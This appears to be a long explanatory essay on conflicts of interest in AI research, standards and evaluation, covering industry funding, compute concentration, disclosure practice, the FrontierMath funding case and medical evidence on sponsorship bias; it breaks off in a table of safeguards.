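# Keeping AI research, standards and oversight independent of the companies and governments that fund them

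## Who pays whom in AI research and oversight, and what a conflict of interest is

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) pay for much of the research into its risks, send staff to the committees that write its technical standards, and often choose the outside organisations that test their products. Governments regulate these companies while also buying from them, investing in them and promoting them as a national industry. Anyone who relies on a judgement about an AI system therefore needs to know who paid for it and in what form. The medical and accounting professions faced this problem decades earlier and wrote rules on what they called "conflict of interest". Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from medicine.

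Few people who work on the problem want complete separation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues for tighter policies but not for "an absolute firewall between industry and academia". The companies have data and skilled people that nobody else has, so cutting every link would leave outside researchers independent but badly informed. The practical task is to decide which links to accept, which to disclose and which to cut.

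### The parties and what they supply

Academics, companies, standards bodies and governments are the main parties. Charities and outside evaluators increasingly stand between them.

| Party | Supplies | Needs from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Money, computing power, access to models and usage data, engineers for committees, jobs | Graduates, credibility, permission to sell, public contracts |
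| Universities | Research, graduates, expert advice, a reputation for neutrality | Grants, computing power, model access |
| Standards bodies | Agreed technical definitions and tests | Experts' time, official recognition |
| Governments | Grants, contracts, public computing, legal force | Technical expertise, private investment |
| Charities | Grants to researchers and evaluators | Donors' wealth, some of it from technology shares |
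| Evaluators | Tests of AI systems and outside opinions on them | Model access, fees or grants |

Money is the easiest kind of support to trace, but it may not be the most important. *In-kind support* is help in a form other than money, such as free model use, computing credits or staff. It can make a researcher more dependent than a grant does, because a grant usually runs for a fixed term. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) points out that researchers at poorer universities often depend on the free tiers of commercial systems, which a company may restrict, slow down or withdraw at any time.

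A company that pays for a university study gets the findings and also some of the university's standing. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics. One, a policy manager at a non-profit, funds student fellowships at universities because they believe research on people belongs there, where it gets ethical oversight and a neutral setting. Another thought that companies doing risky research should become "more academic" if they want it to be rigorous.

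Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European committees CEN and CENELEC, turn general aims like "accuracy" or "robustness" into tests that an engineer can run. Their standards are voluntary in principle, but governments can give them legal force. For example, products that meet a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard requested by the European Commission, are presumed to comply with the law. The committee members who write these standards may be employed by the firms that have to comply.

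A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests an AI system or reviews a developer's safety practices. An *embedded evaluator* is one whose staff work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems. Charities pay for some of this testing so that the developer does not have to. The evaluator then does not depend on the developer for that funding, but it may depend on a donor who made a fortune in the same industry.

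A *tie* is any link that could create a conflict of interest: money, shares, computing credits, access, data, a past, present or hoped-for job, or a close relative's stake. An *indirect tie* runs through a third party, such as a grant from a charity whose donor owns shares in the company under study. Researchers disagree about which ties they should declare. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, most scientists know that they must report payments and stock, but practice varies on past funding, special access to data and collaboration. AI studies are often impossible without special access, so a rule that covers only payments will miss many ties.

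### What the term means

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from the Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, described "a set of conditions" in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary one. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes the passage and gives a patient's welfare and the validity of research as examples of primary interests, and financial gain as an example of a secondary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, refined the wording in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly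 influence "professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest".

The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve. For a researcher it is accurate findings, and for a member of a standards committee it is a test that catches unsafe products. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. The Office of Research Integrity, a US government body, says that non-financial conflicts "permeate the culture of academic research". Most secondary interests are legitimate, even desirable, as long as they do not outweigh the primary one. According to the committee, rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly than ambition, not because it is more corrupting. The committee also cited social science research suggesting that small gifts can sway people's decisions without their noticing.

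A conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect, so having one is not a misdeed. Someone who says "I would never let the money influence me" may be right and still have a conflict. The committee left motives out of the definition because outsiders usually cannot establish them, and a serious attempt would be slow and would intrude on many people's privacy. Most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and the few who can may only manage to do so after the harm. Funding therefore matters, despite some researchers' stronger objection that people should judge the results and ignore it. Many professional decisions are also close calls, with good arguments on either side, and the reader has to trust whoever made the choice.

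Conflicts of interest get confused with bias, corruption, funding effects and capture. Suppose a company pays an evaluator to test a new model and may hire it again next year. The conflict of interest exists from the day they sign the contract. If the evaluator then writes a milder report than the evidence warrants, that is *bias*, though the evaluator may sincerely believe the report. If it agrees to drop a finding in exchange for the next contract, that is *corruption*, which conflict-of-interest rules cannot handle and which calls for investigation and penalties. A *funding effect* is the tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to favour that party more often than other studies do, so it can be seen only across many studies. *Capture* means that an institution meant to serve the public has come to serve the industry it studies or regulates, which can happen without bribery.

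Ordinary disagreement is none of these. A professor with no ties who thinks strict AI rules are premature has a view, and a professor on a company grant who thinks the same may be right. A tie is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

The committee also distinguished the *conflict of obligation*, in which two primary duties collide. For example, an evaluator that discovers how to make a model give dangerous instructions has a duty to report fully to the public and a duty to be careful about spreading the method, but no secondary interest is involved. Governments are often in this position. The US executive order of January 2025 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI made global dominance in AI a policy aim, while other parts of the state remain responsible for protecting people from the technology. Both aims may be legitimate, but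 an agency that has to pursue them together will struggle to look neutral. A government that owns stakes in AI firms also has a conflict of interest. Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to *Economy* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

### People, institutions and appearances

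An organisation can have a conflict of interest, just as a person can. An institutional conflict arises when the organisation's financial interests, or those of its senior officials, put its primary work at risk of undue influence. The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* recounts the best-known case. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-transfer trial at a University of Pennsylvania research institute. The company behind the treatment contributed $25 million to the institute's annual budget and held exclusive rights to products from the research. The institute's director, who was also the lead researcher, had founded the company and kept a stake in it, and the university had a financial interest too. Investigators later questioned the university's oversight of the trial. Even a scientist at the institute with no shares in the company could have depended on managers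 with a financial interest in the trial's success.

A treatment guideline is probably the closest medical parallel to a technical standard. The drug company Amgen was the founding and primary sponsor of a National Kidney Foundation project whose guidelines recommended a higher haemoglobin target for patients with chronic kidney disease. Meeting the target required larger doses of epoetin, which Amgen made. Amgen's financial interest doesn't prove that the recommendation was wrong, but doctors who followed it could not easily tell whether it was.

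Because of that difficulty, people who write about independence distinguish fact from appearance. A reviewer is independent in fact if the funder's wishes make no difference to the conclusions, and independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would find no grounds for suspicion. A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the other. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer looks independent, but it may soften a report because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. A paid reviewer can also be scrupulous and still be distrusted.

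The medical committee accepted that public confidence is a proper goal, but it disliked rules that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts. The contrast implies that nothing is wrong until somebody misbehaves, and it lets the suspicions of badly informed people count as charges. The committee's remedy was to use experience to specify the troublesome circumstances in advance, and to limit accusations to those. Harvard's Ash Center describes an argument by Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung that overzealous rules discredit the sensible ones. Their example is an education economist whom officials barred from work on federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, still had a student loan.

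Conflicts also vary in severity. In the National Academies scheme, undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. A consulting fee paid to a researcher personally is therefore more concerning than a grant paid through the university under a reviewed contract.

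Responses to conflicts of interest vary in strength. *Disclosure* makes a tie public but does not remove it. *Recusal* keeps a person with a tie out of a particular decision. An *arm's-length fund* takes contributions from interested parties but gives them no control over the spending. A *cooling-off period* sets a minimum time between working for a company and judging it, in either order. A *ban* forbids the tie.

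### Why AI is an unusual case

Like drug companies, AI companies fund much of the research on their own products. But AI companies also hold most of the equipment and control access to many of the things outsiders want to study.

The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by 2.7. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which does not cover every owner. The largest known public machine in May 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Even the strongest university-owned supercomputers in the United States are slower still and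 tend to peak at between 0.1 and 10 petaflops, or at most ten quadrillion calculations a second, according to the *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025).

Funding shows the same imbalance, although the usual comparison exaggerates it. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) compares about $20.4 billion in US public grants and contracts for AI over the twelve years to 2024 with $285.9 billion in US private investment in 2025 alone. The periods differ, and private investment pays for much besides research. Chesterman and Loy make a narrower comparison that is older but fairer. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent about that much on its DeepMind laboratory.

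Companies also control much of what AI researchers study. Of 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), 87 came from industry, five from industry and academia together, and one from academia alone. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. A scientist can buy cigarettes in a shop to study them, but can only question a closed AI model on terms that its maker sets. The scientist cannot see how the company trained the model, and the company can end the arrangement. This weakens the reply "judge my results, not my funding", since outsiders often lack what they would need to judge the results. Researchers have more independence with models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are openly released, because they can download and run them. Unrestricted release of this kind was the second most common type in 2025.

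Quartz reports that Google and OpenAI support the AI Index, the source of these figures, and that people who work at AI companies wrote part of it. The count of models is probably sound because it rests on a dataset that Epoch AI publishes, but choosing which models are "notable" involves discretion. The exact numbers are also provisional. A later web edition of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) raised the American total from 50 to 59 and the Chinese total from 30 to 35, but kept the finding that industry produced over 90% of the models.

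Expertise has moved to industry along with the equipment, and this has changed who testifies to lawmakers. According to Stanford HAI, industry supplied 13% of the witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress of 2017–18 and 37% in the Congress that opened in 2025, while the academic share fell from 26% to 15%. Governments are building public computing centres partly to restore some balance. But public money also creates dependence, and Chesterman and Loy point to the recent use of research funding in the United States as a weapon to enforce ideological compliance at universities.

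### One professor, four parties

In a hypothetical case, a professor of computer science has a three-year grant from an AI company, along with free computing credits that her doctoral students depend on. Her published work on testing makes her an obvious choice for the committee drafting a harmonised standard on robustness. Because she sits on the committee, a ministry asks her how strictly to apply the law.

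She has done nothing wrong, and each appointment makes sense by itself. The grant goes to her laboratory rather than to her, which lowers the risk. But the relationship is long, her students' work depends on it, and drafting a test involves dozens of small choices that nobody outside the committee will review. One of those choices might be to set a threshold that her funder's model already meets. Any product that met the standard, including her funder's, would be presumed to comply with the law, though companies could still show compliance by other means. When the ministry asks her whether the threshold is strict enough, it believes it is getting an academic's independent view of the committee's work, but she helped draft the standard, and a company that benefits from the threshold funds her laboratory.

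## Tracing the ties: money, computing power, access and jobs

No single document would list all of that professor's ties, so anyone judging her independence has to check several records and will almost certainly miss something. Her papers may acknowledge the company's grant but omit the computing credits. A summer job from 2022 may appear only on her CV, and a job offer she is still considering will probably appear nowhere.

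### Which ties to look for

It helps to choose the categories before opening any records, so that the list isn't just whatever is easiest to find. GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for social and behavioural research that uses large language models (the systems behind chatbots), has a good set. MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, says a panel of 80 experts drew it up. One item asks authors to declare research funding, free computing or model access, present and past jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models, whether or not they think any of it affected the work. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed example. One author works for the banking group NatWest, which had no role in the study, and a Swiss public grant paid for about $70 of model access. Declaring even that small sum shows readers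 that the authors did not use a company's free credits.

Some AI conferences have similar lists. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a *Funding Transparency Statement* covering all third-party support for a paper, such as cloud services and donated processors. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, adds royalties, patent applications, consulting fees and speaker fees. It advises authors to list a relationship if they are in doubt about it.

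These forms mostly cover past and present ties, and leave out hoped-for jobs and future access to models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found a larger gap in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independent evaluations. Its employment question covers only staff who work for the company under test, or a direct competitor, during the evaluation. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. METR still answered "no", which was correct because the question didn't cover job discussions. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR had apparently not hidden the tie.

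### Where to find them

| Record | What it shows | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgements and competing-interest statements | Grants and sometimes computing credits for one paper | Earlier support, and anything the authors forgot or left out |
| CVs and personal websites | Past jobs, fellowships, awards, some consulting | Amounts, shares, whatever the owner prefers not to list |
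| Company announcements | Award winners, partnerships, investments | Private contracts and unrestricted gifts |
| Publication databases | Company co-authors, past affiliations | Work that never led to a paper |
| Charities' tax filings | Officers, their pay, grants paid out | Often the donors' names |
| Grant databases | Public and some charitable grants, with sums and dates | Most company money |

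In the United States, a private foundation must name the organisations it paid in its annual tax return, so a grant can appear there even if the recipient never mentioned it.

Acknowledgements don't always show how much support was given. *The LLM Effect* (2024) thanks the US Department of Defense for a grant, with its number, and mentions "resources" from a Microsoft research programme. A reader can look up the grant but can't tell whether Microsoft's help was worth $500 or $50,000. A good entry in a list of ties therefore gives the date, the amount (or an estimate, for in-kind support), the conditions and the recipient's name.

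The United Nations' scientific panel on AI did not fully disclose its funding or its members' interests in 2026. Its preliminary report named the funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the report did not give the amounts, the split between money and in-kind support, any conditions attached, or declarations of members' own interests. They did not treat the omissions as evidence of capture. Two months later the journalist Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it had assessed.

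### How far back, and how many steps away

Journals and conferences differ on how long a tie counts. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) used each journal's own limit: three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. NeurIPS and FAccT both use 36 months. A consulting contract that ended four and a half years ago would therefore count only at *Science*. Because the limits vary, it makes sense to record all ties from a researcher's career, with dates, and apply a cut-off afterwards.

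NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) counts family, close personal and doctoral student-adviser relationships as conflicts of interest for reviewers and gives no time limit for them, but it counts co-authorship for only three years.

Ties to a competitor of the company under study belong on the list too, because a rival can gain from a harsh finding. Bak-Coleman points to the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which count a panel member's tie to any company whose drug or device competes with one under discussion. A member with such a tie may join the debate but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. There is already an example in AI, where Anthropic invested in a company called Goodfire in April 2025 and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. The announcements do not make clear whether Anthropic has any control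 over Goodfire.

Funding ties are harder to judge when the money passes through intermediaries. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced money from people who invest in AI companies, through charities, to evaluators. The paper proposes a test that METR itself uses, which is to write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many evaluators fail this test.

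The test is sensible but has no natural stopping point, because almost anyone in a small field is connected to almost anyone else within a few steps. Two further questions narrow it down. Does the party at the far end stand to gain from the finding? Could anyone along the chain cut off the support if they disliked it? For a professor whose pension fund holds a sliver of Google through an index fund, the answer to both is probably no. An evaluator whose main donor owns a large stake in the company under test has a tie that belongs on the list, even if the donor has never asked for anything.

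### The Grey Hoodie Project

The best-known attempt to trace these ties for a group of researchers is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI. They marked each professor "yes", "no", or "unknown" if there was too little information online. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

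The narrow measure included only awards or grants to the professor from one of the companies. The broad measure added company money for a doctorate or postdoctoral post, and any job with the companies, including internships, consulting and visiting positions. Both covered the professor's whole career.

| Professors | Direct funding, where known | As a share of all | Any financial link, where known | As a share of all |
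| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| With an AI ethics paper (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 97% figure means that 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could establish had at some point received money from one of the companies, perhaps as a summer intern twenty years earlier. It does not mean that companies fund 97% of AI ethics professors. The figure also leaves out 16 other ethics professors. If none of them had a link, the true share among the 49 would be 65%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. The same calculation gives a range of 39% to 71% for direct funding. The study probably also missed some funding, because Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete and counted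 a professor who left out a grant as a "no".

The table also shows that professors with an ethics paper were no more likely to have direct company funding than AI professors in general, at 58% for both groups. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because company interest in AI as a whole might explain the ethics figure. The data fit the explanation that companies fund AI research generally and ethics research is funded as part of that. They don't show a campaign aimed at ethicists, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to prove intent.

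The counts also can't show how much money changed hands, how recently, or whether it altered any conclusions. The four universities are rich and prestigious, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he had been an intern at Google, which counts as a link by the broad measure.

### What newer counts add

Later researchers studied more papers in less depth. Employers are the easiest tie to count, because authors list them at the top of the paper. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) reports lower figures for the field's main conference, 5% in 2013–2015 and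 20% in 2019–2021, but it covers only the 100 largest technology companies. Both counts leave out professors who have company grants but list only their university as their affiliation.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined company funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. It used Scopus, a database that takes funders' names from acknowledgements. One person sorted the most common names by hand, and software matched the rest against a list of companies. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers. Over a longer period, the share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The drop may only mean that companies now publish more of their work outside conferences.

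Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of the money, since companies may pick researchers who were already prominent, and they also release software that many papers then cite. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but these figures are much less reliable. Each percentage matches the group's h5-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers. An h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the division favors the smallest group, which here is the company-funded one. They also say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they get this from a correlation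 of 0.133, which has to be squared, giving less than 2%.

The finding on insularity is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of company-funded papers' references that go to other company-funded papers, and subtracted the average share that company-funded, publicly or charitably funded, and unfunded papers give them. The difference was 2 percentage points, which indicates some preference, but the other two groups had an even stronger preference for citing their own. The "recency bias" is real but tiny. Company-funded papers cite work that is on average 4.79 years old, about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cite.

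Acknowledgements include only what authors choose to write, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested how much they leave out. They studied social media research, which depends on companies for data much as AI research does. They searched for employment, funding or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, within each journal's time limit, among the 1,210 authors of 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They used publication data and the companies' published lists of awards, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source.

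They found ties for 49% of the articles, while a reader using the articles alone could have found ties for 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The most common kind was past collaboration, which is usually a weaker tie than a grant and which researchers often don't think to declare, so the 42% doesn't measure how often ties were concealed. But authors who disclosed had much the same mix of ties as those who didn't.

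Only 21% of authors had a tie, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie, which makes the independent majority less visible. About a third of the articles that had an academic editor were assigned to one with a recent tie, and no article disclosed the editor's tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues could compare those editors' CVs with the public records, and only 14% of the years of company funding they found appeared in the records. A list drawn up without CVs would therefore have missed most of those years. Even CVs seldom mention shares or unrestricted gifts, so 49% is probably too low. Their estimate that about 80% of the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with some link to a company is less certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

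### FrontierMath: a tie that no record showed

All of these methods work only if someone has recorded the tie. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without naming its main funder, OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Around the same date, Epoch updated its paper for the fifth time and added a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", The Decoder reported.

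The footnote left out the most important fact, that OpenAI had most of the questions and answers. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not heard about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements to keep the problems from leaking, and according to the post, most believed that only Epoch would have the questions and answers.

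Epoch AI then published its own account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the launch of o3. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits that it should have communicated with them more systematically.

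Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised for the secrecy and described the 50 held-back problems as a way to verify OpenAI's results independently. But bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the set did not exist yet, and Epoch's account says it was still "finalizing" it. Nobody could have run that check at the time of the 25% score. This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders had to rely on its verbal promise not to.

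In November 2024, a careful investigator would have found no acknowledgement, CV entry or company announcement to follow up. The only visible clue was that Epoch had paid dozens of mathematicians for an expensive piece of work, yet its paper listed no funder. Epoch might have refused to answer if asked directly, but a refusal would have been worth recording. After December, an investigator who wrote down only "funded by OpenAI" would still have missed OpenAI's ownership of the benchmark and its access to the answers. These matter more than the money for a benchmark, because a company that holds the answers can train on them.

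Epoch promised to tell contributors about company funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both kinds of agreement without being asked. It also disclosed that the investor Nat Friedman had paid for the pilot. Epoch may test any company's model on the 300 problems and publish the results, but it still needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned a harder set, and Epoch said its new disclosure practices would apply to that work.

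## How a funder changes what is studied and reported

A list of ties shows who had an interest in a finding, but not whether the finding would have been different without those ties. For example, OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath answers, and outsiders still can't tell whether that affected o3's score. The best evidence on how funding usually affects research comes from medicine, where many researchers have compared studies of the same kind of product that had different funders.

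### What drug and device studies show

The main comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They expressed the differences as risk ratios, which divide the rate in the company-sponsored group by the rate in the other group, so 1 means no difference.

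| How often a study has this feature | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
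| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this ratio and low for conclusions. We can learn almost nothing from the figure for harms, because its confidence interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3.

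Company-sponsored studies were more often properly blinded (the people involved did not know who was getting which treatment) and did about as well as other studies on randomisation and follow-up, so sloppy work doesn't explain the gap. The bias probably enters before the trial, when someone picks the comparison drug, the dose or the outcome, and again when someone writes the conclusions. The last row of the table supports the second part of this explanation. A doctor who reads only the conclusions of a sponsored study is more likely to read claims that the results don't support.

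Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, while public funders take on more doubtful ones. That could explain some of the gap without any bias. The reviewers wrote that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but a comparison of existing studies can't fully rule this explanation out. Researchers have reported bigger gaps in other fields. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded only by industry were about seven times more likely than studies with no industry funding to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion.

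### Selection without dishonesty

Company money can bias a whole field even if every researcher in it is honest. Holman and Bruner argued this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), using a formal model and the history of medicine. Their argument applies when researchers use different methods and the field rewards merit.

Suppose a product causes a harm, and 100 honest researchers each write one paper about it. Fifty use a sensitive method that finds the harm 80% of the time, and 50 use a weak method that finds it 20% of the time. A sponsor then gives the weak-method researchers enough money to triple their output.

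| Papers that report the harm | Sensitive method | Weak method | All papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the sponsor's money | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| After the sponsor's money | 40 of 50 | 30 of 150 | 70 of 200 (35%) |

A regulator who counted papers would now think most of the evidence points to safety, although nobody altered a result. The sponsored researchers could truthfully say the money made no difference to their findings. The sponsor may even have believed the weak method was the better one.

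These papers show a funding effect when sorted by funder. Of the 100 papers the sponsor paid for, 80 report no harm, compared with 50 of the other 100, a risk ratio of 1.6. Cochrane's ratios are smaller, so honest researchers and a selective sponsor could in principle produce all of the difference Cochrane found. The size of the effect depends on how much the methods differ. If the two methods found the harm 55% and 45% of the time, tripling the output of the less sensitive one would lower the share of papers reporting harm only from 50% to 47.5%.

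Merit-based rewards then make the bias last. The weak-method researchers have three times as many papers as their colleagues, so they look more productive and are likely to win more jobs, grants and students. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with additional restrictions. Suppose that, in the example, a public fund pays for 100 more papers and shares the money in proportion to past output. The weak-method researchers write 75 of them, 35 of the 100 new papers report the harm, and the overall share stays at 35%. A reader who excluded every company-funded paper would find that only 42.5% of the rest report the harm, because most of the public money went to the researchers the company had chosen to sponsor, and the new papers have no company tie to declare.

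In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors used drugs to try to eliminate extra heartbeats in patients who had survived a heart attack, because the extra beats can set off a fatal rhythm, as Medscape explains. Drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became leaders in the field. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that some of the drugs, which Scientific American identifies as encainide and flecainide, increased the risk of death. A scientist who had checked only whether the drugs stopped the extra beats could have honestly reported that they worked.

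Selection could also occur in social media research. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, leading journals prefer studies with large datasets, and the researchers whom companies choose as partners have more data and money than most of their peers. But companies may have chosen the best researchers. Showing selection of the kind in the example would require comparing what the chosen researchers and their colleagues were finding before the funding began.

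### Which questions researchers ask

A company can change how people understand a harm by paying for good research on its other causes. Coca-Cola has funded work on the link between inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so such research can be accurate and still draw attention away from the sponsor's product. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor and two co-authors call this "industrial distraction". They see a version of it in technology, where companies have supported research on users more than on the design of products. Facebook produced a study attributing polarisation more to users than to its algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter (now X) funded or assisted research on labels that discourage people from sharing bad posts.

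Those examples were picked to make a case, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closer to measuring this in their later study of journals, which found that research with ties to industry was biased in the topics it covered. Company money is probably not the only cause. For years the companies gave outsiders data on what people posted and shared but very little on what the algorithm showed them, so even a researcher with no company money would have found it much easier to study users than algorithms.

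### Which methods they use

Bias in the choice of method is hard to spot because each choice can be reasonable on its own. Most experiments on the effects of social media ask people to give up a platform, or some feature of it, for a few weeks and then look for changes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives two reasons why such experiments may miss harm. Polarisation or depression that builds up over years is unlikely to disappear in a few weeks, and a person who quits still lives among people who haven't, like a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes the resulting conflict, in which experiments often find small effects or none while other kinds of research suggest harm. Many scientists settle the conflict by trusting the experiments. They have good reason to, since random assignment rules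 out many false explanations, but finding no effect after a few weeks doesn't show that years of use are harmless.

Researchers also choose the threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, and scientists usually want it below 0.05. In a 2010 study on well-being, Facebook researchers used a threshold of 0.1. In a 2020 experiment that considered democratic harms, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers reported the effect as not significant, although it would have been significant under the 2010 study's threshold.

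I̶t̶ ̶

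## Choosing a safeguard: disclosure, recusal, arm's-length funds and bans

Most safeguards block only one or two of the ways a company's money can influence research. In the example of the 100 researchers, the share of papers reporting the harm would still have fallen even if the sponsor had declared every payment.

The table ranks the main safeguards from weakest to strongest, by how much they change the relationship between the payer and the researcher. The ranking is rough. For example, a contract that protects the right to publish usually does more than recusal, but it won't help with a committee member who hopes for a job at the company.

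| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Secrecy | A little time | Readers ignore it or adjust too little, and the tie continues |
| Recusal and cooling-off periods | One person's influence on a decision | That person's expertise | Colleagues have the same tie |
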